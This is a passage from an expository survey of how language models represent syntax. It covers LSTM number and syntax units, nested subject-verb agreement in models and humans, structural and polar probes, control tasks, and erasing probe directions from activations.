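C is the cell value, C̃ the candidate, h the output that reaches other units and the word prediction, and f, i and o are the forget, input and output gates. The network computes each gate from a weighted sum. For the forget gate:

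- f(t) = σ(weighted sum of the layer's inputs at word t and all its outputs at word t−1)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It turns 0 into 0.5, +4 into 0.98 and −4 into 0.02.

The example below shows the plural unit, 776, processing "The boys near the car greet". The values are invented, but they follow the pattern that Lakretz and colleagues recorded.

| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Cell value afterwards |
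|---|---|---|---|---|
| boys | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| near | 1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| car | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.0 |

At "boys", the unit replaces its old value with a new one, which is negative because this unit represents plural subjects with negative values. The input gate doesn't close completely until one word later, and Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this delay helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun carries the number. At "car", the candidate value is strongly positive, but the input gate is closed and the cell keeps its value of −1.0.

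The next word is the verb, so the output gate opens, and the unit's output is tanh(−1.0) = −0.76. The unit has negative weights to plural verbs and positive weights to singular verbs. If the weights are −0.5 for "greet" and +0.5 for "greets", the unit adds 0.38 to the score of "greet" and subtracts 0.38 from that of "greets", which roughly doubles the odds of "greet" against "greets". After the verb, the forget gate's value drops, clearing the cell for the next subject.

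When the subject is singular, unit 776's input gate stays nearly closed, and unit 988 stores the number the way unit 776 does for a plural subject. The active unit's output also pushes the other unit's input and forget gates towards zero, so only one holds a strong value at a time.

### The unit that follows the dependency

The input gate opens for "boys" but not for "car", although both are nouns. To find out what controls the gate, Lakretz and colleagues looked for units that track sentence structure. They trained a regression to predict how many nodes of the syntactic tree are open at each word from the outputs of all the units. They chose the test words so that a word's position in the sentence did not predict its depth in the tree. The regression explained 85% of the variation in depth on new sentences, and a few units contributed far more to it than the rest. Removing those units together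 significantly reduced accuracy on most of the sentence types with an attractor.

The cell value of one of them, unit 1150, rises at the subject, stays positive until the main verb and drops right after it. This happens whether two adverbs, a prepositional phrase or a relative clause with its own verb comes between the subject and the main verb.

Unit 1150 also has unusually strong connections to the two long-range number units. Its weights to their forget gates are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average incoming connection, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below it. If everything else in the gates' sums cancels out and unit 1150 adds 4 to the forget gates and subtracts 4 from the input gates, the forget gates are at 0.98 and the input gates at 0.02. The number units then keep their stored number, and new nouns barely affect it. After the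 main verb, unit 1150 turns negative and both settings reverse, so the number units clear their cells and can record a new subject.

The evidence for this last link is weaker than the evidence for the number units. Lakretz and colleagues inferred from the timing and the weights that unit 1150 controls the number units. When they removed units one at a time, including 1150, only the removal of 776 or 988 consistently brought accuracy to around chance. So either other units can compensate for the loss of 1150 or its influence is smaller than its weights suggest. A direct test would be to flip 1150's value mid-sentence and check whether the number units then lose the subject's number.

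### Two subjects at once

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are", the subjects "keys" and "man" both appear before either of their verbs. An LSTM that has stored the number of "keys" in its long-range units has no good place left to store the number of "man", and its short-range units switch to the number of "cabinet". *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) derives this prediction from the circuit and tests it on LSTMs and on people.

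Experiments in Italian used the counterpart of the English network and 19 more networks trained from different random weights. Removing any single unit did not bring accuracy down to chance. The most important unit in the original network, number 815, stores both singular and plural, and without it accuracy on plural subjects with a singular attractor fell from 94% to 75%. Removing the top two units brought the average across all 20 networks to chance. Removing more took it to about 10%, because the networks then chose the singular nearly every time. A similarly small group of units carried the gender of nouns to later adjectives. The finding that only a few units carry long-range information therefore held up, but the division into one singular and one plural unit did not.

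The test compared four kinds of sentence, shown here in English translation. "Inner verb" means the verb of the subordinate clause. The results are for sentences whose two subjects differ in number.

| Type | Example | LSTM on the inner verb | People on the inner verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive, short | The son says that the boy loves | almost no errors | few errors |
| Successive, long | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | almost no errors | few errors |
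| Nested, short | The son that the boy observes avoids | many errors, better than chance | many errors, better than chance |
| Nested, long | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | worse than chance | slightly better than chance |

In the long nested sentences, the LSTM usually gave the inner verb the main subject's number, which its long-range unit was holding, instead of the inner subject's. It handled the main verb much better, even though that verb is further from its subject.

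The human participants, 61 psychology students, read sentences at two words per second and had to spot violations. Missing a wrong verb form counted as an error. Like the network, they made more errors on the inner verb than on the main verb. Unlike the network, they stayed above chance on the long nested sentences, though only just (p = 0.028), and the longer inner dependency did not significantly increase their errors. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that the difference may be one of degree, with the network able to carry one long dependency and people able to carry two but not three.

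The same sentences also rule out the first-noun shortcut, which the English templates could not do because their subjects always came first. In "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows", the long-range unit returned to its baseline after "says" and then stored the number of "friend", which contradicts a rule such as "keep the first noun". In the nested sentences, it kept the number of "son" past the inner verb until the main verb, which contradicts "keep a noun until the next verb".

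The evidence that the models represent the main subject's number is therefore far along the four-step scale. Probes can decode the number, and removing the units that hold it damages agreement only for subjects of the matching number. Giulianelli's correction shows that adjusting the representation changes the verb. The effect extends to several sentence structures, a second language and networks trained from other starting points, and the two obvious shortcuts don't explain it. But neither group ran a swap test on the stored number.

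### Is the limit a matter of memory?

The prediction about nested sentences assumes that a handful of units can hold only one grammatical number at a time. In *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) found that LSTMs are not always limited in this way. They trained networks on an artificial language of noun-like, verb-like and filler words, which let them vary the depth of nesting and the distance between words separately. In one LSTM, a single unit stored the grammatical numbers of three nouns at once by using a different scale for each, much as the digits of 0.101 hold three separate values. When 12 filler words stood between the nouns and verbs, this code failed even for two nouns.

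So an LSTM can learn to hold several grammatical numbers at once if its training text contains enough nested sentences. Such sentences are rare in Wikipedia, and multiple nesting hardly occurs in ordinary speech. However, training on nested sentences did not produce a general rule. Lakretz and colleagues compared six kinds of recurrent network, including some with an added stack, a form of memory designed for nested structures. At the nesting depths they were trained on, all six handled longer distances than those in training, but none reliably handled deeper nesting.

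In deeply nested sentences, the LSTMs often got the innermost and outermost verbs right and the middle ones wrong. Similarly, people tend to accept a doubly nested sentence with a missing verb only if the missing verb is the middle one.

### Transformers and the effect of examples

A transformer doesn't have to store two subjects in the same few cells, so one might expect it to handle "man" and "keys" equally well. *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2022) tested four sizes of GPT-2, two sizes of RoBERTa, a transformer that sees the words on both sides of a blank, and two Italian models. The Italian models did badly even on the short nested sentences.

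On English sentences like "The keys that the man holds are", the models were close to perfect on the inner verb. Adding three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are", pushed them below chance. GPT-2 failed only when a singular inner subject stood between two plural nouns. All the GPT-2 models also leaned towards plural verbs in general, which may explain part of the failure. The explanation for the LSTM can't simply carry over, since GPT-2 hasn't overwritten "man" by the time it reaches the verb. The cause was unknown in 2022, though researchers have since found agreement neurons in transformers.

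The human participants, however, had practised on 40 sentences at the start of each session and received feedback after every trial, while the models got no examples. Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with Chinchilla, a transformer from DeepMind, and put a few example sentences before each test sentence. Lappin (2026) reports in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that two examples were enough for the 7-billion-parameter version to match or beat people. The 70-billion version beat them on almost all the nested structures, and eight examples improved both versions. Millière (2024) points out in *Language Models as Models of Language* that the much larger GPT-3 also failed without examples, so size alone had not solved the problem. Millière also describes Lampinen's reanalysis of the human data, which found that even after practice, people were near chance the first few times they met a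 difficult structure.

Two sentences are too few to teach a network English agreement, so Chinchilla must have learned most of what it needed during training. The earlier failure therefore reflects how the models were tested more than what they could do. Chinchilla's result also removes the apparent difference between people, who handled nested sentences, and transformers, which did not. Lappin links the models' advantage to memory, since they can consult all the earlier words while people have to filter what they keep.

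Newer models still lose accuracy as nesting deepens. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested six of them with questions about 360 sentences nested up to six levels deep. Half described plausible events and half implausible ones, with the same syntax. The models' accuracy advantage on plausible sentences grew with depth, to a median of more than 25 points, so they relied increasingly on what usually happens in the world. People also struggle with nested sentences. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), they averaged 28.3% on questions about seven kinds of difficult sentence, including doubly nested ones, while GPT-5 with reasoning switched on scored 88.9%.

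Linguists traditionally explain the human failures by separating competence, the rules a speaker knows, from performance, the use of those rules with limited time and memory. On this view, people know a rule that allows any depth of nesting but run out of memory when they apply it. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that the distinction has no clear counterpart in language models, because there is no reason to expect more time or working memory to change their behaviour on nested sentences. Lampinen's finding that examples changed the models' behaviour weakens this argument somewhat, although giving a model examples is different from giving it more time or memory.

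A recursive procedure would apply the same operation to the inner subject and verb as to the outer pair. The LSTM instead uses its long-range units for the outer pair and its short-range units for the inner one, and the short-range units follow the latest noun. The depth of the syntactic tree can be decoded from the LSTM's activations, but Lakretz and colleagues did not find a mechanism that applies the recursive rule a grammar would use to build the tree. More memory would help this network only if training also taught it to store the inner subject in it.

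## Reading syntactic trees out of activations

Lakretz and colleagues could decode each word's depth from their LSTM, but many different trees have the same word depths. A grammar's tree also specifies which word depends on which. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, looked for this fuller structure in the activations of networks trained only on text.

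Their method treats a dependency tree as a table of distances, where the distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them. Hewitt's blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019) gives the example "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". In its tree, "chef" is one edge away from "was" and "store" is four edges away, although it comes right before "was". A complete table of distances determines the tree, because the words at distance 1 are exactly the linked ones. So if the distances between a network's word vectors matched the distances in the tree, the vectors would encode the tree.

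### From vectors to a score

Word vectors contain much besides syntax, so Hewitt and Manning did not compare them directly. They learned a matrix B that maps each vector into a new space and measured distances there. For words i and j with activations h(i) and h(j) at one layer:

- probe distance d(i, j) = ‖B(h(i) − h(j))‖²
- loss for a sentence of n words = (1/n²) × the sum, over all pairs, of |tree distance(i, j) − d(i, j)|

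Training adjusts B to reduce this loss on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences that linguists have annotated with trees. The network's weights stay fixed, and the same B has to work for every sentence.

The square in the first formula makes it possible to match trees that ordinary distances cannot. Suppose a verb has three dependents, each 1 edge from the verb and 2 edges from the other dependents. Ordinary distances cannot match these edge counts, because each dependent would have to lie exactly opposite both of the others across the verb. Squared distances can match them if the dependents lie one unit from the verb in three perpendicular directions, since Pythagoras' theorem then gives 1 + 1 = 2 for each pair. Hewitt and Manning also found that squaring consistently worked better in practice.

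The tree for the sentence "Keys to cabinets rust quickly" has four edges: keys–rust, keys–to, to–cabinets and rust–quickly. Each cell below gives the tree distance followed by an invented probe distance.

| | to | cabinets | rust | quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keys | 1 / 1.1 | 2 / 1.9 | 1 / 1.6 | 2 / 2.4 |
| to | | 1 / 0.9 | 2 / 2.2 | 3 / 3.1 |
| cabinets | | | 3 / 1.4 | 4 / 3.3 |
| rust | | | | 1 / 1.2 |

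The errors in the ten cells add up to 4.1. The formula counts each pair in both orders, so the loss is 8.2/25, or about 0.33.

To get a tree from the probe distances, one computes the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. One method adds links from shortest to longest, skipping any that would close a loop. This adds to–cabinets (0.9), keys–to (1.1), rust–quickly (1.2) and cabinets–rust (1.4). All five words are now connected, so keys–rust (1.6) is skipped. The undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS) is the share of true edges that the tree recovers. Here it is 3 out of 4, or 75%, but the missing edge, keys–rust, determines whether the verb is "rust" or "rusts".

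Hewitt and Manning applied the probe to ELMo, which consists of LSTMs that read a sentence in both directions, and to BERT, a transformer trained to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. They compared these models with four baselines that contain useful information about words or their order but have not been trained to learn grammar from context. The last column gives the correlation between true and predicted distances.

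| Source of the tree | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo's word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| The same vectors, averaged with those of nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 |
| The same vectors, passed through an untrained LSTM | 59.8 | 0.73 |
| ELMo, first layer | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |
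| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 |

The first row shows that nearly half of the edges in English newspaper text join neighbouring words. An untrained LSTM scores 11 points higher, mostly through simple departures from the chain of neighbours. Measured against the untrained LSTM, training accounts for about 23 of BERT-large's 82.5 points. Scores stopped rising once the probe's space had 64 to 128 dimensions, compared with 1,024 in BERT-large's vectors.

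Since UUAS ignores the direction of an edge, Hewitt and Manning trained a second matrix to make the squared length of each word's vector equal to the word's depth in the tree. In BERT-large, this matrix identified the top word of the sentence 90% of the time, compared with 64% for the untrained LSTM.

### Adding direction and labels

Distances alone can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat", because in both sentences each noun is one edge from the verb. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, proposed that the direction of the line between two linked words encodes their relation. Their Polar Probe also learns a single matrix B, and its loss has two parts. One is Hewitt and Manning's distance loss. The other, with ten times the weight, compares pairs of edges, where an edge s is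 the difference between the vectors of two linked words:

- angle loss for edges s and s′ = (cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)², where t is 1 if the edges have the same label and 0 otherwise

This pushes all subject edges to point in one direction and all object edges in a perpendicular direction. To label a new edge, the probe compares it with the average edge for each label and picks the label whose average aligns most closely. The sign of the cosine between the new edge and that average shows which word is the head.

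The researchers trained the probe on web text and measured how often two edges with the same label were better aligned than two with different labels. Chance is 50%. The Polar Probe reached 95%, the structural probe 74%, and a Polar Probe on an untrained language model 50%. The unprocessed activations gave 80%, probably because words of the same part of speech lie close together, so some of the apparent information about grammatical relations is information about parts of speech. The Polar Probe recovered the correct link, direction and label for 70.2% of edges in BERT-large, and for 62.9% and 60.6% in the open 7-billion-parameter models Llama 2 and Mistral. That is nearly twice the share recovered from the structural probe's space, while the plain attachment score was about the same.

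They also tried nested sentences such as "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher". In a two-dimensional plot of the probe's space, the words of the main clause had almost the same positions with or without the nested clause. This suggests a reusable representation of the main clause, though a plot of average positions can hide many wrong trees for individual sentences.

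### What a probe can learn by itself

Researchers train probes on the correct answers, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by also training probes on a meaningless version of each task. For parts of speech, each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag. For dependencies, each word randomly gets one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The network cannot have learned these assignments from text, so the probe has to memorise them. The paper defines selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one. The table shows the results, in per cent, for the first layer of ELMo.

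| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real heads | Random heads | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

A probe with one hidden layer learned the random attachment rules slightly better than English dependencies, so its 92.3% on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the simplest probe memorised a great deal. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from easier access to each word's identity.

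*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that random tags may be recoverable from activations, contrary to the test's assumption. Each random tag depends only on the word, and activations contain the word's identity, so a probe can use that identity to find the tag. The paper's own probe scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. This would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests in the same study had suggested the opposite.

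Control tasks therefore show how much a type of probe could memorise, which is a reason to prefer simple probes, but they don't show how much it memorised on the real task. Real dependencies are harder to memorise word by word, since "keys" attaches to different words in different sentences. Hewitt and Manning's probe is about as simple as Hewitt and Liang recommend, and it did poorly on ELMo's context-independent word vectors, so it can't build trees from word identity alone. It could still use other cues that correlate with syntax, such as meaning and word order.

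### Unfamiliar words and distant words

In most sentences, meaning helps to identify the dependencies. Without any representation of subjects, a probe could learn that "chef" and "cook" tend to be linked. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (Hall Maudslay and Cotterell, 2021) removed this cue by training probes on ordinary sentences and testing them on sentences in which invented words with regular English endings replaced many of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. The correct trees stayed the same.

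All the probes got worse. For a probe trained to predict the tree itself rather than the distances, UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, though BERT still beat a baseline of context-free word vectors by 20.4 points. The structural probe was measured by distance correlation, against a baseline of the most common tree for each sentence length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037 and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 fell to 0.580, just below the 0.584 from linking every word to its neighbour.

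Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack syntax, because the probes may have learned to use meaning during training. A fair test would also train the probes on invented words, but the researchers had too few of them. They add that undirected, unlabeled trees are an easy target for probes. A five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees of this kind, and some are much more common than others. Adding directions and the 36 labels of a standard annotation scheme raises the number to more than a billion.

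Their test is harder than the nonsense sentences of Gulordava and colleagues, which consist of real words, because a model has to infer even the part of speech of an invented word from its ending and context. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found that the surprisal of two real words hardly affected whether a probe linked them correctly, so unexpected words alone are not much of a problem for the probe.

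The same study found that both the structural and the Polar Probe became less accurate as the number of words between the two linked words grew, and as the link lay deeper in the tree. In simple sentences with adverbs between subject and verb, a gap of three words lowered accuracy on the subject-verb link by about 40 percentage points. At a depth of 10, the probes did no better than distances between the unprocessed activations. The Polar Probe's accuracy fell more slowly with word distance than the structural probe's, perhaps because learning the labels made it rely less on word order.

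In sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are big", where a single prepositional phrase separates the subject from the verb, the Polar Probe produced more wrong trees than correct ones. It tended to link the verb to both nouns, and it made more errors when the nouns had the same number. A language model choosing a verb form, by contrast, is most likely to make a mistake when the nouns differ in number. The probe already has the verb, so a noun that matches it in number is a plausible subject.

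The examples in Hewitt's blog post had looked better, with subject and verb staying close in BERT-large's space despite several nouns between them, although other links in the trees were wrong. Diego-Simón and colleagues also found the problem somewhat milder in BERT than in models that read only from left to right. They list several possible causes. Most dependencies in the training text join neighbouring words, which biases the probe towards short links. The network may store trees in a form that no single matrix can recover, or it may represent some of them wrongly. Retraining probes on sentences with long links would test the first cause. Overall, the probes still did far better than a rule that links neighbouring words.

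An average over all dependencies combines many kinds of link. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, separately scored about 40 grammatical relations in five transformers. Fixed expressions and the "was" of passives scored near the top. Links between a main clause and an adverbial clause, as in "The cookies burned because I forgot them", scored near the bottom, although they are about as common as the passive "was". The distance between the linked words explained much of the difference between relations. Accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off.

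Relations were also harder to recover when the words that can serve as their heads had more diverse vectors, even after Vigneaux and colleagues had accounted for distance. They suggest this is because attention has to find the head from the dependent, which is harder when the possible heads lie in many different directions. They have not tested this directly.

When relations were grouped by how the probe's accuracy on them changes with distance, the groups partly matched grammatical categories. Relations between function words and nouns tended to fall together, as did relations whose heads are verbs. None of these patterns appeared in a RoBERTa model trained on shuffled sentences, so they depend on word order in the training text. The probe therefore recovers short links with predictable heads well and links between clauses poorly, whereas a grammar treats every edge of the tree alike.

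### Which linguists' tree?

The probe learns whatever trees the annotators drew, and linguists disagree about how to draw them. Universal Dependencies (UD), an annotation scheme for many languages, links content words directly to each other. In "The dog has chased the cat from the room", UD puts "chased" at the top, links it directly to "room", and makes "from" depend on "room". A rival scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), puts "has" at the top and links "chased" to "from" and "from" to "room".

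The choice between SUD and UD affects the score. The tree given above for "Keys to cabinets rust quickly" follows SUD, in which "to" joins the two nouns. In UD, "cabinets" would depend directly on "keys", and "to" on "cabinets". Only two of the probe's four edges would then be correct, and its score would fall from 75% to 50% with no change in the activations.

Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, trained probes on UD and SUD trees for the same sentences in 13 languages. With a multilingual version of BERT, probes scored about 3 points higher on UD than on SUD in the seventh layer, and 4 points higher when they could combine all layers. The gap was more than 10 points in Italian and Japanese, but probes scored higher on SUD in Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish. Full parsers that also adjusted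 BERT's weights reached 89.9% on UD and 89.6% on SUD, so the UD trees were not simply easier to learn.

UD's advantage may come from the shape of its trees rather than from BERT organising sentences around content words. Kulmizev and colleagues found that the advantage correlated with how much the two schemes' trees differ in shape. SUD trees are taller, with an average height of 5.9 edges against 4.2 for UD. If probes lose accuracy on deep links, as Diego-Simón and colleagues found, the probe itself gives UD an advantage. UD links are slightly longer on average (3.1 words against 3.0), which should have the opposite effect, but that difference is small.

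Hewitt and Manning chose distances over heads, hoping to avoid part of this dispute. Many disagreements are about which of two linked words is the head, and the distances are the same either way. But different treatments of "from" link different words, so the distances differ.

Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, instead looked for a distinction that UD does not make at all. It comes from Chomsky's Minimalist Program, in which the grammar builds a sentence in stages called phases. Once a phase is complete, later operations can reach only its edge, so a displaced word such as "what" has to pass through the edge of each phase on its way to the front. Chen and Chin compared three kinds of question:

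| Question | Phase boundaries that "what" crosses | UD distance, "what" to "him/he" | UD distance, "him/he" to "eat/ate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| What did she expect him to eat? | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| What did she think he ate? | 3 | 2 | 1 |

They trained structural probes on UD distances in 13 models from four families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and applied them to 1,000 sets of these questions. The UD distances are the same in all three questions, so any systematic difference in the probe's distances must come from something else. In all 13 models, the distance between "what" and the embedded subject was largest in the question with "think", as the count of boundaries predicts. The distance between the embedded subject and its verb was larger in "expect him to eat" than in "see him eat", and smallest in "think he ate". This order held at most layers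 in all 13 models. The differences were modest, about 5 to 20% of the probe distance.

The extra word "to" could explain the larger distance in "expect him to eat". Word count can't explain the smaller distance in "think he ate", because the pronoun and verb are adjacent both there and in "see him eat". Chen and Chin attribute it to the additional phase that "he" and "ate" share, which should draw them together. However, a phase boundary also separates these words and should push them apart, so the explanation requires the first effect to outweigh the second. A theory with two opposing effects can accommodate a change in either direction. A simpler possible explanation is that the probe's training text contains many pairs like "he ate" and few like "him eat".

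In a further experiment, every model showed the same ordering when the same main verb was used with different kinds of embedded clause, so the meaning of "think" or "expect" is not the cause. Chen and Chin then used activation patching to replace only the main verb's activation with that of a verb from another type of question. The words after it stayed the same, which rules out explanations based on their form. In 8 of the 13 models, the two distances moved in opposite directions, as the phase account predicts, so the main verb influences how these models represent the clause after it. But the experiment measured only probe distances, and Chen and Chin leave open whether the models' predictions depend on them.

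### Do better trees go with better judgements?

If a model relied on its tree to choose the verb form, one might expect models with more accurate trees to do better on minimal pairs. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* by training three syntax probes on each of 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The first was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. The second, the orthogonal probe, replaces that probe's matrix with a rotation followed by a separate scaling of each dimension. The third, the head-word probe, predicts the head of each word, so it also captures the direction of each dependency.

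They also trained a control probe to recover the distance between two words in GloVe, a set of word vectors that ignore context. This distance is unrelated to syntax, and the control compared only words with the same part of speech. Richer activations might improve a model's results on every kind of probe and also on BLiMP, and the control was meant to detect this.

For each model, they took the layer where the probe worked best on newspaper sentences, applied the probe to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP, and used its score to predict the model's accuracy on the minimal pairs. The table gives the slope of each regression with its p-value in brackets. A slope of 0.133 means that a probe score 10 points higher goes with BLiMP accuracy 1.3 points higher. The p-values for individual phenomena are corrected for testing 13 of them.

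| Minimal pairs | Structural probe | Orthogonal probe | Head-word probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of BLiMP | 0.133 (0.117) | 0.127 (0.157) | 0.000 (0.998) |
| Subject-verb agreement | −0.108 (1.0) | −0.119 (1.0) | −0.205 (1.0) |
| Filler-gap dependencies | −0.028 (1.0) | −0.100 (1.0) | −0.125 (1.0) |
| Anaphor agreement | 0.165 (0.019) | 0.173 (0.002) | 0.102 (1.0) |

Only accuracy on anaphor agreement, the choice between forms like "himself" and "herself", had a significant relationship with a syntax probe. But the control probe, which had learned nothing about syntax, predicted accuracy on irregular verb forms about as well (p = 0.009), so Agarwal and colleagues treat the anaphor result as probably accidental. For agreement and filler-gap dependencies, where a tree should be most useful, all the slopes are slightly negative.

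An overall tree score could hide a relationship if only one edge matters, so they also looked at single edges in four difficult sets of minimal pairs. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the critical edge joins "prints" and "aggravate". In the filler-gap sentences, it joins the question word to the verb it belongs to. For each pair, they recorded whether the structural probe found the edge and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched in only 40 to 60% of cases for most models. Unrelated outcomes can easily match that often. If a model is right on 60% of pairs and the probe finds the edge in half of the sentences, they would match by chance in 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50% of cases.

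A third comparison, made within each model, tested whether its trees were better for sentences it judged correctly than for those it judged incorrectly. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 sets showed a significant difference in this direction for at least five models.

These results rule out using a probe's attachment score in place of a grammar test, because comparing two models' trees doesn't show which one handles agreement better. Across 32 models, the structural probe's fit on all of BLiMP corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.07 to 0.57, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The interval is about −0.51 to 0.16 for agreement and −0.36 to 0.33 for filler-gap dependencies, which makes a strong positive relationship unlikely in both cases. These intervals treat the models as independent, but many are different sizes of the same model, so the real uncertainty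 is greater.

The lack of a correlation across models is weak evidence about how any one of them computes agreement. All 32 could use the link between "keys" and "are" to find the subject's number, yet differ in how strongly the nearest noun influences the verb's number, which would then determine their ranking on BLiMP. Lakretz and colleagues found something similar in their LSTM, whose long-range units usually held the right number even when the network chose the wrong verb. A positive correlation would also have been ambiguous, because better training could improve trees and judgements separately.

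The critical-edge test comes closer to the mechanism, but it depends on the probe getting the edge right. Probes often fail to link subject and verb across a prepositional phrase, so some mismatches may only be probe errors. An edge between "prints" and "aggravate" also doesn't encode that "prints" is plural, which the model needs too.

*Derivational Probing* (2025) suggests that the layer at which a tree appears may matter more than its final accuracy. In BERT, the probe recovered small phrases such as "the brilliant architect" in lower layers, but the links between the main verb and its direct dependents only in higher layers. The layer at which these verb links appeared was related to whether BERT chose the right verb form. But BERT-base got only 16 of the 1,000 agreement pairs wrong, so the comparison for that model is based on very few errors.

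Agarwal and colleagues did not intervene on the models, so their comparisons could not show whether a model uses its tree. Showing that would require changing the tree inside the network and recording what happens to the verb.

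## Erasing or altering the decoded syntax

To test whether a network uses the information a probe decodes from its activations, researchers can intervene by deleting or reversing the part of an activation that the probe relies on. They then check whether the model's predictions change in the way the grammar implies. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers and found that only 19% used interventions.

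### Deleting a direction

A linear probe for number has a list of weights θ, one for each entry of the activation h. Leaving aside a constant, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is the score θ·h, and a positive score means "plural". Deleting the part of h that lies along θ gives every word a score of zero:

- erased activation = h − (θ·h / ‖θ‖²) × θ

Here ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. In the invented example below, a tiny network represents each noun by two numbers.

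| Noun | Activation | After deleting (1, 1) | After deleting (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| key | (−1, −3) | (1, −1) | (0, −3) |
| keys | (3, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 1) |
| box | (−3, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, −1) |
| boxes | (1, 3) | (−1, 1) | (0, 3) |

A probe with θ = (1, 1) scores the plurals at 4 and the singulars at −4. For "keys", the formula subtracts (4/2) × (1, 1) from (3, 1), which leaves (1, −1). It moves "key" to the same point, which removes the distinction in grammatical number, but the difference between "key" and "box" remains.

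A probe with θ = (1, 0) also classifies all four nouns correctly, using only the first coordinate. Deleting its direction doesn't remove number, because the second coordinate is still positive for plurals and negative for singulars. *Null It Out* (2020) therefore uses *iterative nullspace projection*, which trains a new probe on the erased activations, deletes that probe's direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label. In the example, a second round deletes the second coordinate and leaves every noun at (0, 0), which removes number but also the difference between "key" and "box".

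*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes deleting a single, better-chosen direction to limit this collateral damage. One of its two methods uses the line between the average activations of the two classes, which in the example is the direction (1, 1). In tests that covered gender but not syntax, one such deletion removed about as much linearly readable information as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

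An edit can also reverse a property. Subtracting twice as much as erasure does along (1, 1) moves "keys" from (3, 1) to (−1, −3), which is the vector for "key". Doing the same along (1, 0) gives (−3, 1), which matches none of the nouns.

### What BERT loses without a property

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied the iterative method to BERT-base. They blanked out one word at a time, erased a property from the 768 numbers that the last of the model's 12 layers computes for the blank, and measured how often BERT still predicted the missing word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

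| Property | Commonest label | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words right, intact | Words right, property erased | Words right, random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.4 | 71.2 | 820 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 13.2 | 78.3 | 675 | 57.0 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 31.8 | 84.4 | 240 | 57.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Type of name | 86.1 | 90.7 | 95 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
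| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.5 | 35 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.2 | 52 | 57.7 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

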